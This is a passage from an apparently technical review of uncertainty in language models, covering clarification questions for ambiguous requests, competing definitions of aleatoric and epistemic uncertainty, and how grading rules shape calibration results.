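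The benefit of asking for clarification also depended on the model and on what users were likely to mean. Clarifying every translation raised GPT-3's accuracy from 50% to 85.8% but lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat to 43.2%. On AmbigQA, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy by 18.1 points when every reading counted equally, but by only 10 points when Zhang and Choi used the original annotators' answers as a sample of what users meant. One reading is often much more likely than the rest, so a model can usually be right by assuming it.

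### Choosing which question to ask

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, compute the expected reduction directly and use it to choose between questions. They define a task as ambiguous if some solutions meet all its stated requirements but are not what the user wants. This definition doesn't depend on the model, and they warn that a model can be very uncertain about a perfectly clear task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would instead define ambiguity relative to the model and measure it by I(Y;C|x).

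At each turn, the model samples possible solutions and several candidate questions, then works out the reply each solution implies for each question. The system asks the question whose implied replies have the highest entropy. If all solutions are equally likely and each implies exactly one reply, this entropy equals the expected information gain. With 20 candidate solutions, a yes-or-no question that splits them 10 to 10 has an expected gain of 1 bit, while one that splits them 18 to 2 has an expected gain of 0.469 bits.

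They tested the method on a guessing game with 15 animals and ten yes-or-no questions per game. After each question, the model ranked ten guesses. It scored 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if that animal wasn't on the list. The table gives average scores after the tenth question.

| Model | Highest gain, equal weights | Highest gain, model's probabilities | Model picks from five questions | Model writes one question |
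|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 5.9 |

Computing the gain helped only when the calculation gave every sampled animal equal weight. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities did worse with all three models. This is a practical difficulty for the framework of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, which relies on the model's own distribution. A model that strongly favours certain answers may choose questions of little use to a user who wants something else.

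In a second experiment, the model wrote programs and generated questions about their intended behaviour, for example by proposing a test case for the user to confirm or reject. The benchmark's reference program supplied the user's answers. On 47 competition problems from the APPS benchmark, four such questions raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 36% to 62.9% when the model wrote the questions directly, and to 75.3% when the system chose those with the highest gain. When the questions were instead about the correct output for a given input, accuracy rose to 75.1% and 87.2% respectively.

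Not all of that improvement comes from resolving ambiguity. Kobalczyk and colleagues discarded any program that failed a test collected so far, so the tests also caught ordinary bugs. They acknowledge that the low initial accuracy may reflect the model's limitations and that examples can help even when a task is clear. So even if asking the user reduces uncertainty, that uncertainty may not have come from ambiguity.

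The method selects a question but doesn't decide whether to ask one or when to stop. The system could subtract a penalty for each reply from the expected gain, and stop when no question has a gain larger than its penalty. The experiments used a constant penalty and a fixed number of questions. If the system did stop this way, the remaining ambiguity would become aleatoric in Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's sense, and when this happened would depend partly on the user's patience.

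### Whether newer models ask

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested whether newer models ask about ambiguous requests without being told that the requests are ambiguous. For each possible reading of a request, they gave a simulated user the details that identify that reading. For up to ten turns, the model could answer or ask a question, and the simulated user corrected any wrong assumptions. A conversation counted as clean if it contained no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

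On AmbigQA, 31.8% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 30.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's were clean. The dataset had 1,142 questions and 3,649 readings, so a model that always answered under one of the listed readings without asking a question would have a clean rate of about 31%. Both models behaved much like this. GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88, and both asked few unnecessary questions. They tended to assume the best-known reading, such as a film rather than a radio programme.

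Dutta and colleagues then tried several ways of getting GPT-5.4 to ask questions, including INTENT-SIM, which they set to ask one whenever the entropy exceeded 0.5. The table gives the AmbigQA results. The figures for wrong assumptions and for repeated and irrelevant questions are averages per conversation, and irrelevant questions are given less weight early in a conversation.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean |
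|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| INTENT-SIM | 62.0% | 1.85 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 29.6% |
| Told to ask if the request is ambiguous | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Detailed instructions based on past mistakes | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

INTENT-SIM made almost no difference. Telling the model to ask prevented most of the wrong assumptions, but conversations became more than twice as long and the model often repeated itself. The detailed instructions worked best, though Dutta and colleagues developed them from conversations on the same three benchmarks used for the comparison. Further training may also help. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports that rewarding models for targeted clarification improved accuracy and made conversations more efficient, including in subject areas absent from the training.

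These clean rates probably make the models' habit of assuming a reading look worse than it is in ordinary use. Dutta and colleagues gave every reading equal weight, but GPT-3's much smaller gain on the sampled AmbigQA readings suggests that many users mean the most obvious one. The test also didn't measure how often users mean each reading or how much an extra question bothers them, and we would need to know both to decide whether a model should have asked.

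## Whether there is one Bayesian standard to match

Bayesian researchers mostly share a formula for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but they don't all agree on what the two terms mean, so the prompting definitions may have no single Bayesian standard to match. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls the entropy decomposition "arguably most common" among entropy-based approaches, but notes that Wimmer and colleagues have challenged it. Other papers use the same two terms for different quantities.

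### Seven meanings of two words

Kirchhof and colleagues list seven competing definitions and compare them using a learner that faces a yes-or-no question after training has ruled out all but two models. One model assigns "yes" a probability of 1, and the other assigns it a probability of 0. The last column of the table applies each definition to this learner, assuming that the two models are equally plausible and that one of them is right.

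| Definition | Principle | The learner with two opposite models |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic as number of models | How many models the learner thinks could fit the data | Low, since only two are left |
| Epistemic as disagreement | How much the plausible models' predictions differ | 1 bit, the maximum |
| Epistemic as density | How far the input is from the training examples | Depends on the examples near this question |
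| Epistemic as leftover | Total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty | 1 bit, if average entropy is the aleatoric part |
| Aleatoric as the best model's risk | The error that the best model in the chosen class would still make with unlimited data | 0 |
| Aleatoric as true variance | How much the real answer varies for this exact input | 0 |
| Labels of the practitioner | Which uncertainties someone intends to reduce | Epistemic if they plan to collect more data |

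The Bayesian formula measures disagreement. It also fits the leftover definition, because mutual information is total entropy minus average entropy.

Some papers combine two of these meanings. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) says that a learner's epistemic uncertainty is higher when its posterior is less concentrated, then measures that uncertainty with the entropy formula. But if the posterior is spread over many networks that all make the same prediction, the mutual information is zero even though the learner is very unsure which network is right.

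### A learner left with two opposite models

Wimmer and colleagues compare the two-model learner with one that considers every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 equally likely. They regard the second as completely ignorant, since it has ruled nothing out. The formula gives these results, along with two narrower beliefs that they also discuss:

| Belief about the probability of "yes" | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
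|---|---|---|---|
| Either 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

Measured by mutual information, the learner that has ruled out all but two models has over three times as much epistemic uncertainty as the one that has ruled out nothing. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance.

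They propose several rules that a good measure should satisfy. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest for the completely ignorant learner, which mutual information violates. Another is that moving a belief up or down the scale without changing its spread should leave epistemic uncertainty the same. The last two rows of the table break this rule, although only slightly. (Wimmer and colleagues print 0.04 and 0.08 for these rows, but the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043.)

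Together with one further rule, these rules give the two-model learner the same epistemic uncertainty as the ignorant learner. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude from these rules that it must be close to zero, which doesn't follow. Under the further rule, spreading a belief out without changing its average must never lower epistemic uncertainty. If we draw a probability from the ignorant learner's belief, toss a coin with that chance of landing heads, and replace the probability with 1 for heads or 0 for tails, we spread the belief out, keep its average at 0.5 and get exactly the two-model belief. The two-model learner must therefore have at least as much epistemic uncertainty as the ignorant one, which already has the maximum, so the two are equal. Wimmer and colleagues also consider a strict version of the spreading rule, in which uncertainty must rise, but this contradicts the rule that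 ignorance has the maximum.

The "nearly minimal" answer comes from counting models, which ignores how much their predictions differ. Two models that give "yes" probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 count the same as two that give 0 and 1, although choosing between the first two would barely change the prediction. The mutual information for the first pair is only 0.00007 bits.

The two measures suit different purposes. Disagreement matters when deciding whether to rely on the next answer, because the two-model learner could be completely wrong. The other measure is more useful for judging how much a learner still has to find out. The two-model learner has less to find out, because one correctly labelled example would show which model is right, while the ignorant learner would need many examples to estimate the probability accurately.

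The same applies to the networks that were split between Holloway and Johansson for the 1967 *Jungle Book* film. Their epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit, which a researcher who counts plausible answers could call nearly minimal.

### Errors from a model that is too simple

Researchers also disagree about aleatoric uncertainty when no model in the chosen class can fit the data. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. Even with unlimited data, the best line misses most of the curve, and the remaining error is called model bias.

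On one view, model bias is aleatoric because more data cannot remove it. On the other, only variation in the real answer for the same input should count as aleatoric, and model bias does not qualify because a more flexible model could remove it.

Suppose the right answer is always "yes" for half the inputs and always "no" for the rest, but the model has to give every input the same probability of "yes". With enough data, the posterior settles on 0.5. The average entropy is then 1 bit and the mutual information is zero, so the Bayesian formula counts the whole bit as aleatoric. But the true variance is zero because each input has one fixed answer.

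The choice matters in practice because a developer who labels this error aleatoric may decide it isn't worth trying to reduce. It also affects the epistemic part wherever researchers define that part as the remainder. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that language models of the same size share errors, which raise the same issue because a larger network would make fewer of them.

### How well the formula predicts the effect of more data

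If aleatoric uncertainty is the part that more data cannot remove, an estimate of it should stay roughly constant as the training set grows. Wimmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), using between 1% and 100% of each dataset for training. They compared an ensemble of ten networks with a model that drew samples from an approximate posterior around a single network. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew.

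They also reduced the resolution of the images, in one setting to 3 × 3 pixels. The aleatoric estimate rose. They had expected the epistemic estimate to rise somewhat too, but in most cases it stayed very low even when accuracy collapsed. This result is less of a problem for the formula, because shrinking an image destroys information that no amount of training can recover.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Bickford Smith and colleagues, explains why an aleatoric estimate can fall. People usually want the epistemic term to measure how much total entropy would fall if the model received unlimited new data, which nobody can observe in advance. The mutual information estimates this reduction from the model's current beliefs, and the average entropy estimates the entropy that would remain. Both estimates can be badly wrong while data are scarce.

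For example, suppose a learner watching coin tosses starts by considering every probability of heads equally likely, and updates its beliefs perfectly after each toss. The table compares the formula's estimate of the fall in entropy with the fall that unlimited tosses would produce.

| Tosses so far | Entropy now (bits) | Estimated fall | Actual fall, fair coin | Actual fall, coin that always lands heads |
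|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.279 | 0 | 1 |
| One head | 0.918 | 0.197 | −0.082 | 0.918 |
| Five heads, five tails | 1 | 0.058 | 0 | Impossible |
| Ten heads | 0.414 | 0.051 | −0.586 | 0.414 |

If the coin is fair, the learner becomes overconfident after seeing one head, and more data would raise its entropy to 1 bit. The formula can't predict a rise, because mutual information is never negative. The formula's estimate is right on average over the coins the learner considers possible, weighted by plausibility, but it can be far too high or far too low for the actual coin.

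Bickford Smith and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind with a fair coin, and another with numbers drawn from a bell curve. They gave the learner 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations and repeated each setting 50 times. The gap between the formula and the actual fall in entropy could be large with few observations, and it shrank as the data grew. In both simulations, the model could represent the truth and its Bayesian updates were exact, so the errors came only from limited data. A neural network's approximate posterior and any model bias would add further errors.

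Mutual information works well for choosing training examples despite these errors. Bickford Smith and colleagues point to active-learning experiments in which total entropy estimated the long-run fall better, but choosing examples by mutual information still produced more accurate models. They suggest that mutual information is better understood as estimating how much information the next example will give about the model's parameters. In their simulations, it estimated this short-run gain more accurately than the long-run fall. Active learning depends on the short-run gain because it selects one or a few examples at a time. They don't claim that the same pattern holds everywhere.

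### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues want to replace the aleatoric–epistemic split. They argue that two terms can't cover everything researchers have used them for, including a model's own uncertainty, its accuracy and the variability of the data.

They begin with a decision. Someone must choose an action a without knowing the truth z, and a loss function ℓ(a,z) says how bad each action would be for each possible truth. The person picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the model's current predictions. That lowest expected loss is the uncertainty, written h:

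h[p] = min over a of E_p[ℓ(a,z)]

If the action is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. If the action is to state a probability for every answer and the loss is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer, h is the entropy. So entropy is the right measure for that decision rule, not for every use of a model.

Suppose a quiz program loses 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.2 points for declining to answer. If its best answer has a probability of 0.9, it should answer, and its uncertainty is 0.1. If the probability is 0.6 or 0.5, it should decline, so its uncertainty is 0.2 in both cases, even though the entropy is higher at 0.5.

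The next step is to specify how someone will gather more data. For m new examples collected under a policy π, the expected reduction in uncertainty is

EUR(π,m) = h[p_n] − E[h[p_{n+m}]]

where p_n is the prediction after n examples and the average is over the data that the policy would really produce. Letting m grow without limit splits h[p_n] into a reducible and an irreducible part.

If reducible uncertainty is the part that more data would remove, the definition has to specify which data. Suppose the quiz program is split evenly between Holloway and Johansson for the 1967 film, so it declines to answer and its uncertainty is 0.2. If the developer trains it on articles about that film and it learns the answer, its uncertainty falls by 0.2. If the developer collects only articles about the 2016 film and the program learns nothing about the older one, its uncertainty doesn't fall, however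 many articles it reads.

This resembles the proposal by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues to define uncertainty relative to an experiment, except that they average over outcomes the model itself predicts. Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reduction using the real source of data, so it can be negative, as it was for the fair coin.

The definition needs no posterior over parameters and applies to any method that turns data into predictions, including in-context learning, so it should suit a single language model better than the Bayesian formula does. But it is hard to calculate, because nobody knows exactly what the new data will contain, and retraining a large model on many possible datasets would take far too much compute. Researchers have to simulate the new data with the current model and approximate the retraining, which brings back some of the errors in the original formula. Bickford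 Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the effect of a limited amount of new data, because both approximations are likely to get worse as the amount grows.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also separate a model's uncertainty from its performance. With the logarithmic loss, comparing a model with a reference distribution gives the same formula as the true-distribution decomposition. They use "predictive performance" for what Tomov and colleagues call total uncertainty, "discrepancy" for epistemic uncertainty, and "data dispersion" for aleatoric uncertainty. They don't consider any of the three to be the model's own uncertainty, because each depends on something outside the model.

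### Estimates that rise and fall together

Even if researchers agreed on the formula, its two terms might not separate two kinds of uncertainty in practice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the formula to twelve methods for approximating a distribution over predictions, including dropout and deep ensembles. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and checked whether images with high aleatoric estimates also had high epistemic estimates.

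The rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, though Kirchhof and colleagues give the range as 0.8 to 0.999. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are less common in ImageNet, so models have fewer examples to learn from. To estimate its size, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the models' epistemic estimates with how much human annotators disagreed about each image. Using a related decomposition, they found a correlation of at most 0.45, so the dataset alone can't explain values near 1.

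Much lower correlations are also possible. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images. Its scores had almost no correlation with annotator disagreement, and a correlation of only 0.15 with the entropy of an ordinary classifier. The method was also the best at detecting deliberately corrupted photographs, the usual test of epistemic uncertainty. But it was the only method trained with corruptions of that type and strength, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was stronger.

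The correlations show that the formula's two scores rank images in nearly the same order, so having both adds little for tasks that depend on ranking. They don't show that the two concepts are the same. Neither score can exceed the total entropy, so both must be small when the averaged prediction is confident, and both can be larger when it isn't. The split between them can also contain information that the rankings leave out. Suppose three images have aleatoric estimates of 0.08, 0.5 and 1.8 bits and epistemic estimates of 0.02, 0.5 and 1.2 bits. The rank correlation is exactly 1, but the epistemic share of the total is 20%, 50% and 40%.

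Mucsányi and colleagues also tested only image classifiers fully trained on large datasets. Epistemic uncertainty might be easier to separate from aleatoric uncertainty when data are scarce, although artificially increasing epistemic uncertainty did not lower the correlations much. Nobody has run a comparable test on large language models, where training an ensemble of separate models is usually too expensive.

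Kirchhof and colleagues conclude from these correlations and several theoretical arguments that nobody can split the two kinds of uncertainty exactly. This is true of the real quantities, because a learner who doesn't know which model is right also doesn't know how random the answer is. The ignorant learner's 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty is an average over possibilities from 0 to 1 bit, and the actual coin's entropy could be anywhere in that range. The formula still splits total entropy exactly into average entropy plus mutual information, whatever the posterior, and Wimmer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't dispute the mathematics.

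### The case for keeping the words

Despite their criticism, Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms, as long as each paper defines them and states what the estimate is for. In 2024, about one new preprint a day used "aleatoric" or "epistemic" in its title or abstract, so readers can quickly tell from these words roughly what a method is for. The ICLR blog post suggests writing "uncertainties" in the plural, as a reminder that each word covers several quantities.

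The active learning results support this defence. On two of three problems, Depeweg and colleagues' learner did better when it chose examples by mutual information than by total entropy, and the improvement didn't depend on mutual information being an accurate forecast of the long run. A score can be useful for choosing the next example even if "epistemic uncertainty" is a questionable name for it.

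Bickford Smith and colleagues would rather drop the split, because they think the shared names have led researchers to design and test methods on a false basis. Under their own framework, a paper must also state a decision, a loss and a way of gathering data. A paper that stated all three could probably keep the old terms without misleading anyone.

The formula is still a usable standard for comparing the prompting definitions with the Bayesian ones, because its terms have exact values once the posterior is fixed. But it can't provide an agreed meaning of "epistemic". A prompting score that differs from the mutual information isn't the Bayesian disagreement term, though it could still fit one of the other definitions in the list.

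### Ambiguity in surveys of language models

Surveys of uncertainty in language models tend to give the standard definitions and then use ambiguous input as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, define aleatoric uncertainty as coming from noise in the dataset and epistemic uncertainty as coming from the model's lack of knowledge. They call ambiguous prompts "inherently aleatoric" because, they argue, even a perfect model could not resolve a question such as "What is the capital of this country?"

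*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) says that aleatoric uncertainty arises when the correct responses vary, as when a prompt for a story has many equally good continuations. It attributes this uncertainty to the ambiguity of human language and calls it irreducible, even with further training. This definition is close to the true-distribution one, but ambiguity doesn't explain the story example, because a clear request for a story can still have many good responses.

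Both surveys say that retrieval, which adds documents to the prompt, can reduce epistemic uncertainty. A user's clarification also adds text to the prompt, yet both surveys classify the ambiguity it removes as aleatoric. If "irreducible" means that training can't help, that explains why ambiguity is aleatoric, but not why retrieval counts as reducing epistemic uncertainty. The difference may be that retrieval supplies a fact the model could have learned in training, while a clarification supplies something only the user knows. Neither survey states this rule in its definitions.

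Both surveys also describe the two categories as too coarse for language models and add a third, called input uncertainty. Ou and colleagues define it by varying the input while keeping the parameters fixed, whereas the Bayesian formula does the opposite. Their category covers paraphrases and noise as well as ambiguity, so a model that is sensitive to wording would have high input uncertainty even on a clear question. Liu and colleagues describe input clarification ensembling as a way to measure input uncertainty.

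As the *Jungle Book* cases showed, ambiguity is aleatoric under the Bayesian formula if every plausible network spreads its answers over the readings in the same way, but not if each network always answers according to one reading and that reading differs between networks. Liu and colleagues' argument about a perfect model depends on such a spread, because uncertainty remains after the right parameters are learned only if a network with those parameters gives more than one answer. Both terms of the formula are zero if every network always answers for the same country, or if every network outputs "Which country do you mean?", which is probably the best response to the question.

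## What the choice of definition changes in tests of confidence and calibration

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that a calibration test needs only a confidence score for each example and a judgement of whether the answer is correct. The test does not use the aleatoric and epistemic parts of a model's uncertainty, so relabelling those parts changes neither the score nor the judgement.

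The definitions still affect the results indirectly. A researcher who sees ambiguity as a flaw in the question may drop ambiguous questions or accept an answer to any reasonable reading. One who expects the model to work out what the user meant may mark an answer wrong if it fits a different reading. The definitions also affect what a system does when its uncertainty is high, such as searching for facts, asking the user or refusing to answer.

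### How the grading rule changes calibration

Suppose many people ask who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, half of them meaning the 1967 film and half the 2016 film. A model that knows both films gives each actor a probability of 0.5, so it answers "Sterling Holloway" with a confidence of 0.5. If the grader picks one of the people at random and checks the answer against the film they meant, the model is right half the time, so it is calibrated. If the grader accepts an answer that is right for either film, the model is always right and is underconfident by 0.5. The table also includes a model that gives the same answer with a confidence of 1.

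| Confidence in "Holloway" | Graded by what a random asker meant | Graded by any valid reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Calibrated | Too low by 0.5 |
| 1 | Too high by 0.5 | Calibrated |

Both confidence levels are defensible. A confidence of 0.5 includes the uncertainty about which film the user means, while a confidence of 1 reflects only the uncertainty that remains once the film is specified, which is zero for this model. In the clarification-based decomposition, 0.5 corresponds to the total uncertainty and 1 to the uncertainty left after clarification.

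Dropping ambiguous questions avoids the choice but can hide a large error. Suppose half the questions in a test are clear, and the model answers them with 80% confidence and 80% accuracy. The other half are like the one about the snake, and the model answers them with 50% confidence. The expected calibration error is 0 if the grader goes by what the askers meant, 0.25 if any valid reading counts, and 0 again if the researcher drops the ambiguous half. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that the rule for correctness has a "profound impact" on the conclusions of such experiments, especially for free-text answers.

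### Calibration and abstention on ambiguous questions

In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the calibration of Google's PaLM under two grading rules. They call uncertainty about what a question means "denotational", which is a third name for ambiguity, and uncertainty about its answer "epistemic". They leave aleatoric uncertainty aside.

For ambiguous questions, the model first stated an interpretation and then answered it. The researchers compared three confidence scores. The first, likelihood, is the probability the model assigns to its output. The second, repetition, is the share of ten sampled answers that match the model's most likely answer. The third, diversity, is 1 minus the ratio of distinct answers to samples.

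Loose grading accepted the answer to any listed reading of the question. Strict grading accepted only the answer to the listed reading closest to the one the model had stated. On AmbigQA, accuracy was 44.8% under loose grading and 41.9% under strict grading. The last two columns of the table show the largest share of questions the model could answer with at least 80% accuracy, starting with its most confident answers.

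| Score | Calibration error, loose | Calibration error, strict | Answered at 80% accuracy, loose | Answered at 80% accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.316 | 0.287 | 17.4% | 12.4% |
| Diversity | 0.114 | 0.085 | 16.1% | 13.0% |
| Repetition | 0.120 | 0.147 | 26.2% | 20.6% |

Stricter grading improved the calibration of the likelihood and diversity scores but worsened that of the repetition scores, although the model's answers and confidence scores were the same. The errors for likelihood and diversity fell by 0.029, exactly the drop in accuracy, which suggests that these scores were too low throughout. The error for repetition rose by almost as much, so those scores were probably too high. Likelihood scores were especially prone to being low because the stated interpretation made some outputs longer, and longer texts tend to have lower probabilities.

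Cole and colleagues' statement that strict grading did not change the order of the results holds for the AUROCs but not for every measure. On questions whose answer depends on the date, repetition was the score that let the model answer the most questions at 80% accuracy under loose grading (13.5%) but the fewest under strict grading (2.4%). The strict figures for all three scores were between 2.4% and 3.0%, so their order could be due to chance.

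Neither rule takes into account what the user meant. Strict grading tests whether the model's answer is correct under the model's own interpretation. If the model says it is answering about the 1967 film, a correct answer about that film would pass, even if the user meant the other one.

The grading rule also affects when a model should abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a test encourages guessing if it scores mistakes and abstentions the same. If a test instead gives 1 point for a right answer, takes off 3 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The model that knows both *Jungle Book* films should answer if any valid reading counts, but should abstain or ask which film is meant if only the asker's reading counts.

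A system could handle ambiguous questions separately if it could recognise them, but the scores that Cole and colleagues tested identified them poorly. The best method classified 58% of questions correctly, compared with 53% for always guessing "ambiguous".

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, treat ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty and use a model's internal signs of it to try to improve calibration. They averaged the differences between the model's internal activity on ambiguous sentences and on clarified versions of them to get "ambiguity directions". They then fine-tuned the model with a penalty on changes to its activity outside those directions.

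With Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, this method cut a smoothed version of the calibration error from 0.543 to 0.090. Ordinary fine-tuning alone cut it to 0.127, so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The same penalty with random directions gave 0.136. On a measure that also reflects how useful the confidence is for decisions, the method and ordinary fine-tuning scored almost the same, at 0.778 and 0.777. Nikas and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't necessarily show that they found the model's representation of ambiguity.

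### Questions with several right answers

A clear question can cause a similar problem if it has several right answers. Wang and Ni give the example of a model asked 20 times to name an over-the-counter headache drug. It answers acetaminophen 6 times, ibuprofen 12 times and something wrong twice. A randomly chosen answer from these 20 has a 90% chance of being right, but only 30% of them are acetaminophen. Agreement measures how often the model gives one particular answer, which matches the chance of being right only when there is a single right answer.

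One benchmark has 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers, and uses the same templates throughout to keep the difficulty similar. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B as percentages.

| Right answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Confidence from agreement between samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

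Confidence measured by agreement was on average close to accuracy when questions had one right answer, but 25.8 points too low when they had six. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy instead shrank from 46.8 points to 30.6, mostly because accuracy rose. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, agreement fell by only 5.6 points, probably because the model could produce fewer of the right answers.

Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the sampled answers. On the full mixture of questions, this raised the AUROC for correct answers from 0.753, using agreement, to 0.767. They call this calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking. The sum can be the same for several right answers as for a mixture of right and wrong ones. If each distinct answer counts once, the sum is 1 for a network split evenly between Holloway and Johansson for the 1967 film, and also 1 for a network split evenly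 between two right answers.

### Benchmarks that assume one right answer

Many recent calibration figures come from multiple-choice tests, which largely avoid these problems. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the models' stated confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Some of the questions are deliberately unknowable. When four options are equally likely, the calibrated confidence is 25% whether the obstacle is chance or missing information, so the score doesn't depend on the kind of uncertainty.

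*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) more directly assumes that each question has one right answer. It adds up a model's confidence in each of four options and treats 100% as the ideal total, which is correct if the options are mutually exclusive. But if the question about the snake listed both Holloway and Johansson, and the grader accepted either film, a calibrated model would give each 100%, for a total of 200%.

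*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that current models are overconfident on average but underconfident on the easiest tasks. Findings like this may not carry over to a chatbot whose users ask ambiguous questions, because the grading rule can affect how miscalibrated the model appears there, and even whether it appears overconfident or underconfident.

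### Second-order calibration

Ordinary calibration can't show whether a model's uncertainty reflects real variation or missing knowledge. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The X-rays with this prediction may all be genuinely ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. The model is calibrated in both cases, because half of the patients need a cast.

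A second, independent opinion on each X-ray separates the two cases:

| X-rays with a 50% prediction | Both doctors say yes | They disagree | Both say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| All genuinely ambiguous | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Half clearly yes, half clearly no | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) build this idea into training by using pairs of independent answers. If the model lacks information, being given the first answer should change its prediction of the second.

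To measure the effect for an answer y, let p₁(y|x) be the model's first prediction and p₂(y|y,x) its prediction after seeing y given once. The estimated variance is

V(y|x) = p₁(y|x) · [p₂(y|y,x) − p₁(y|x)]

For the genuinely ambiguous X-rays, one doctor's "yes" leaves the probability of another "yes" at 0.5, so V is zero. For the X-rays that the model can't tell apart, one "yes" raises the probability of another to 1, so V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The square root of V is then 0.5, which is the distance between the 50% prediction and the true probability of 0 or 1.

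A model is second-order calibrated if, across inputs it doesn't distinguish, it reports both the average true probability and how much the true probabilities vary. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of answers. It gives a guarantee about the true probability p(y|x):

P(|p₁(y|x) − p(y|x)| ≥ √(V/β)) ≤ β

If V is 0.0005 and β is 0.05, the true probability is within 0.1 of the prediction for at least 95% of such inputs. This guarantee applies to the inputs as a group, so the error on any particular input may be larger than 0.1.

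A second guarantee limits how often a model gives answers that the true process never gives, which the paper calls statistical hallucinations. This rate is at most 1 minus the average of p₁(y|x)/p₂(y|y,x). Suppose a model gives Holloway and Johansson equal probability for the 1967 film, but has learned that two correct answers to such a question always match. The ratio is 0.5/1 for either name, so the rate is at most 50%, and the model is wrong half the time.

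Whether ambiguity counts as missing knowledge depends on how the researcher collects the pairs. Take the original question about the snake, which names no film. If two people each choose a film independently, the first answer gives no information about the second person's choice, so V is zero and the ambiguity counts as variation in the world. If both people know which film one particular user meant but the model's prompt doesn't specify it, the first answer identifies the film. V is then 0.25 for each name, and the ambiguity counts as missing knowledge.

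One of the paper's experiments has the second structure. A model learned to cross a simulated frozen lake from pairs of routes by experts who both knew where the unsafe ice was. When the model couldn't see that location, the method treated this as missing knowledge, so its decoding rules chose safe routes over routes across the lake.

Another experiment used images that more than 50 people had labelled. The average variance across an ensemble of eight networks was 0.014, while the ensemble's average squared error was 0.053. When the researchers scrambled part of each image and added extra classes, the error rose to 0.148, but the variance stayed at 0.014. For the best model trained on pairs, the estimate was 0.054 before these changes and 0.153 after, close to its actual errors of 0.052 and 0.150. The networks in the ensemble evidently made similar errors, which the variance between their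 predictions does not measure.

The test most like a chatbot used a transformer with 19 million parameters, trained to make true statements about digits of π. The bound on hallucinations generally held, but the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases reached about 10,000. The researchers recommend collecting pairs for fine-tuning large models but did not test this.

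#### From pairs to the Bayesian formula

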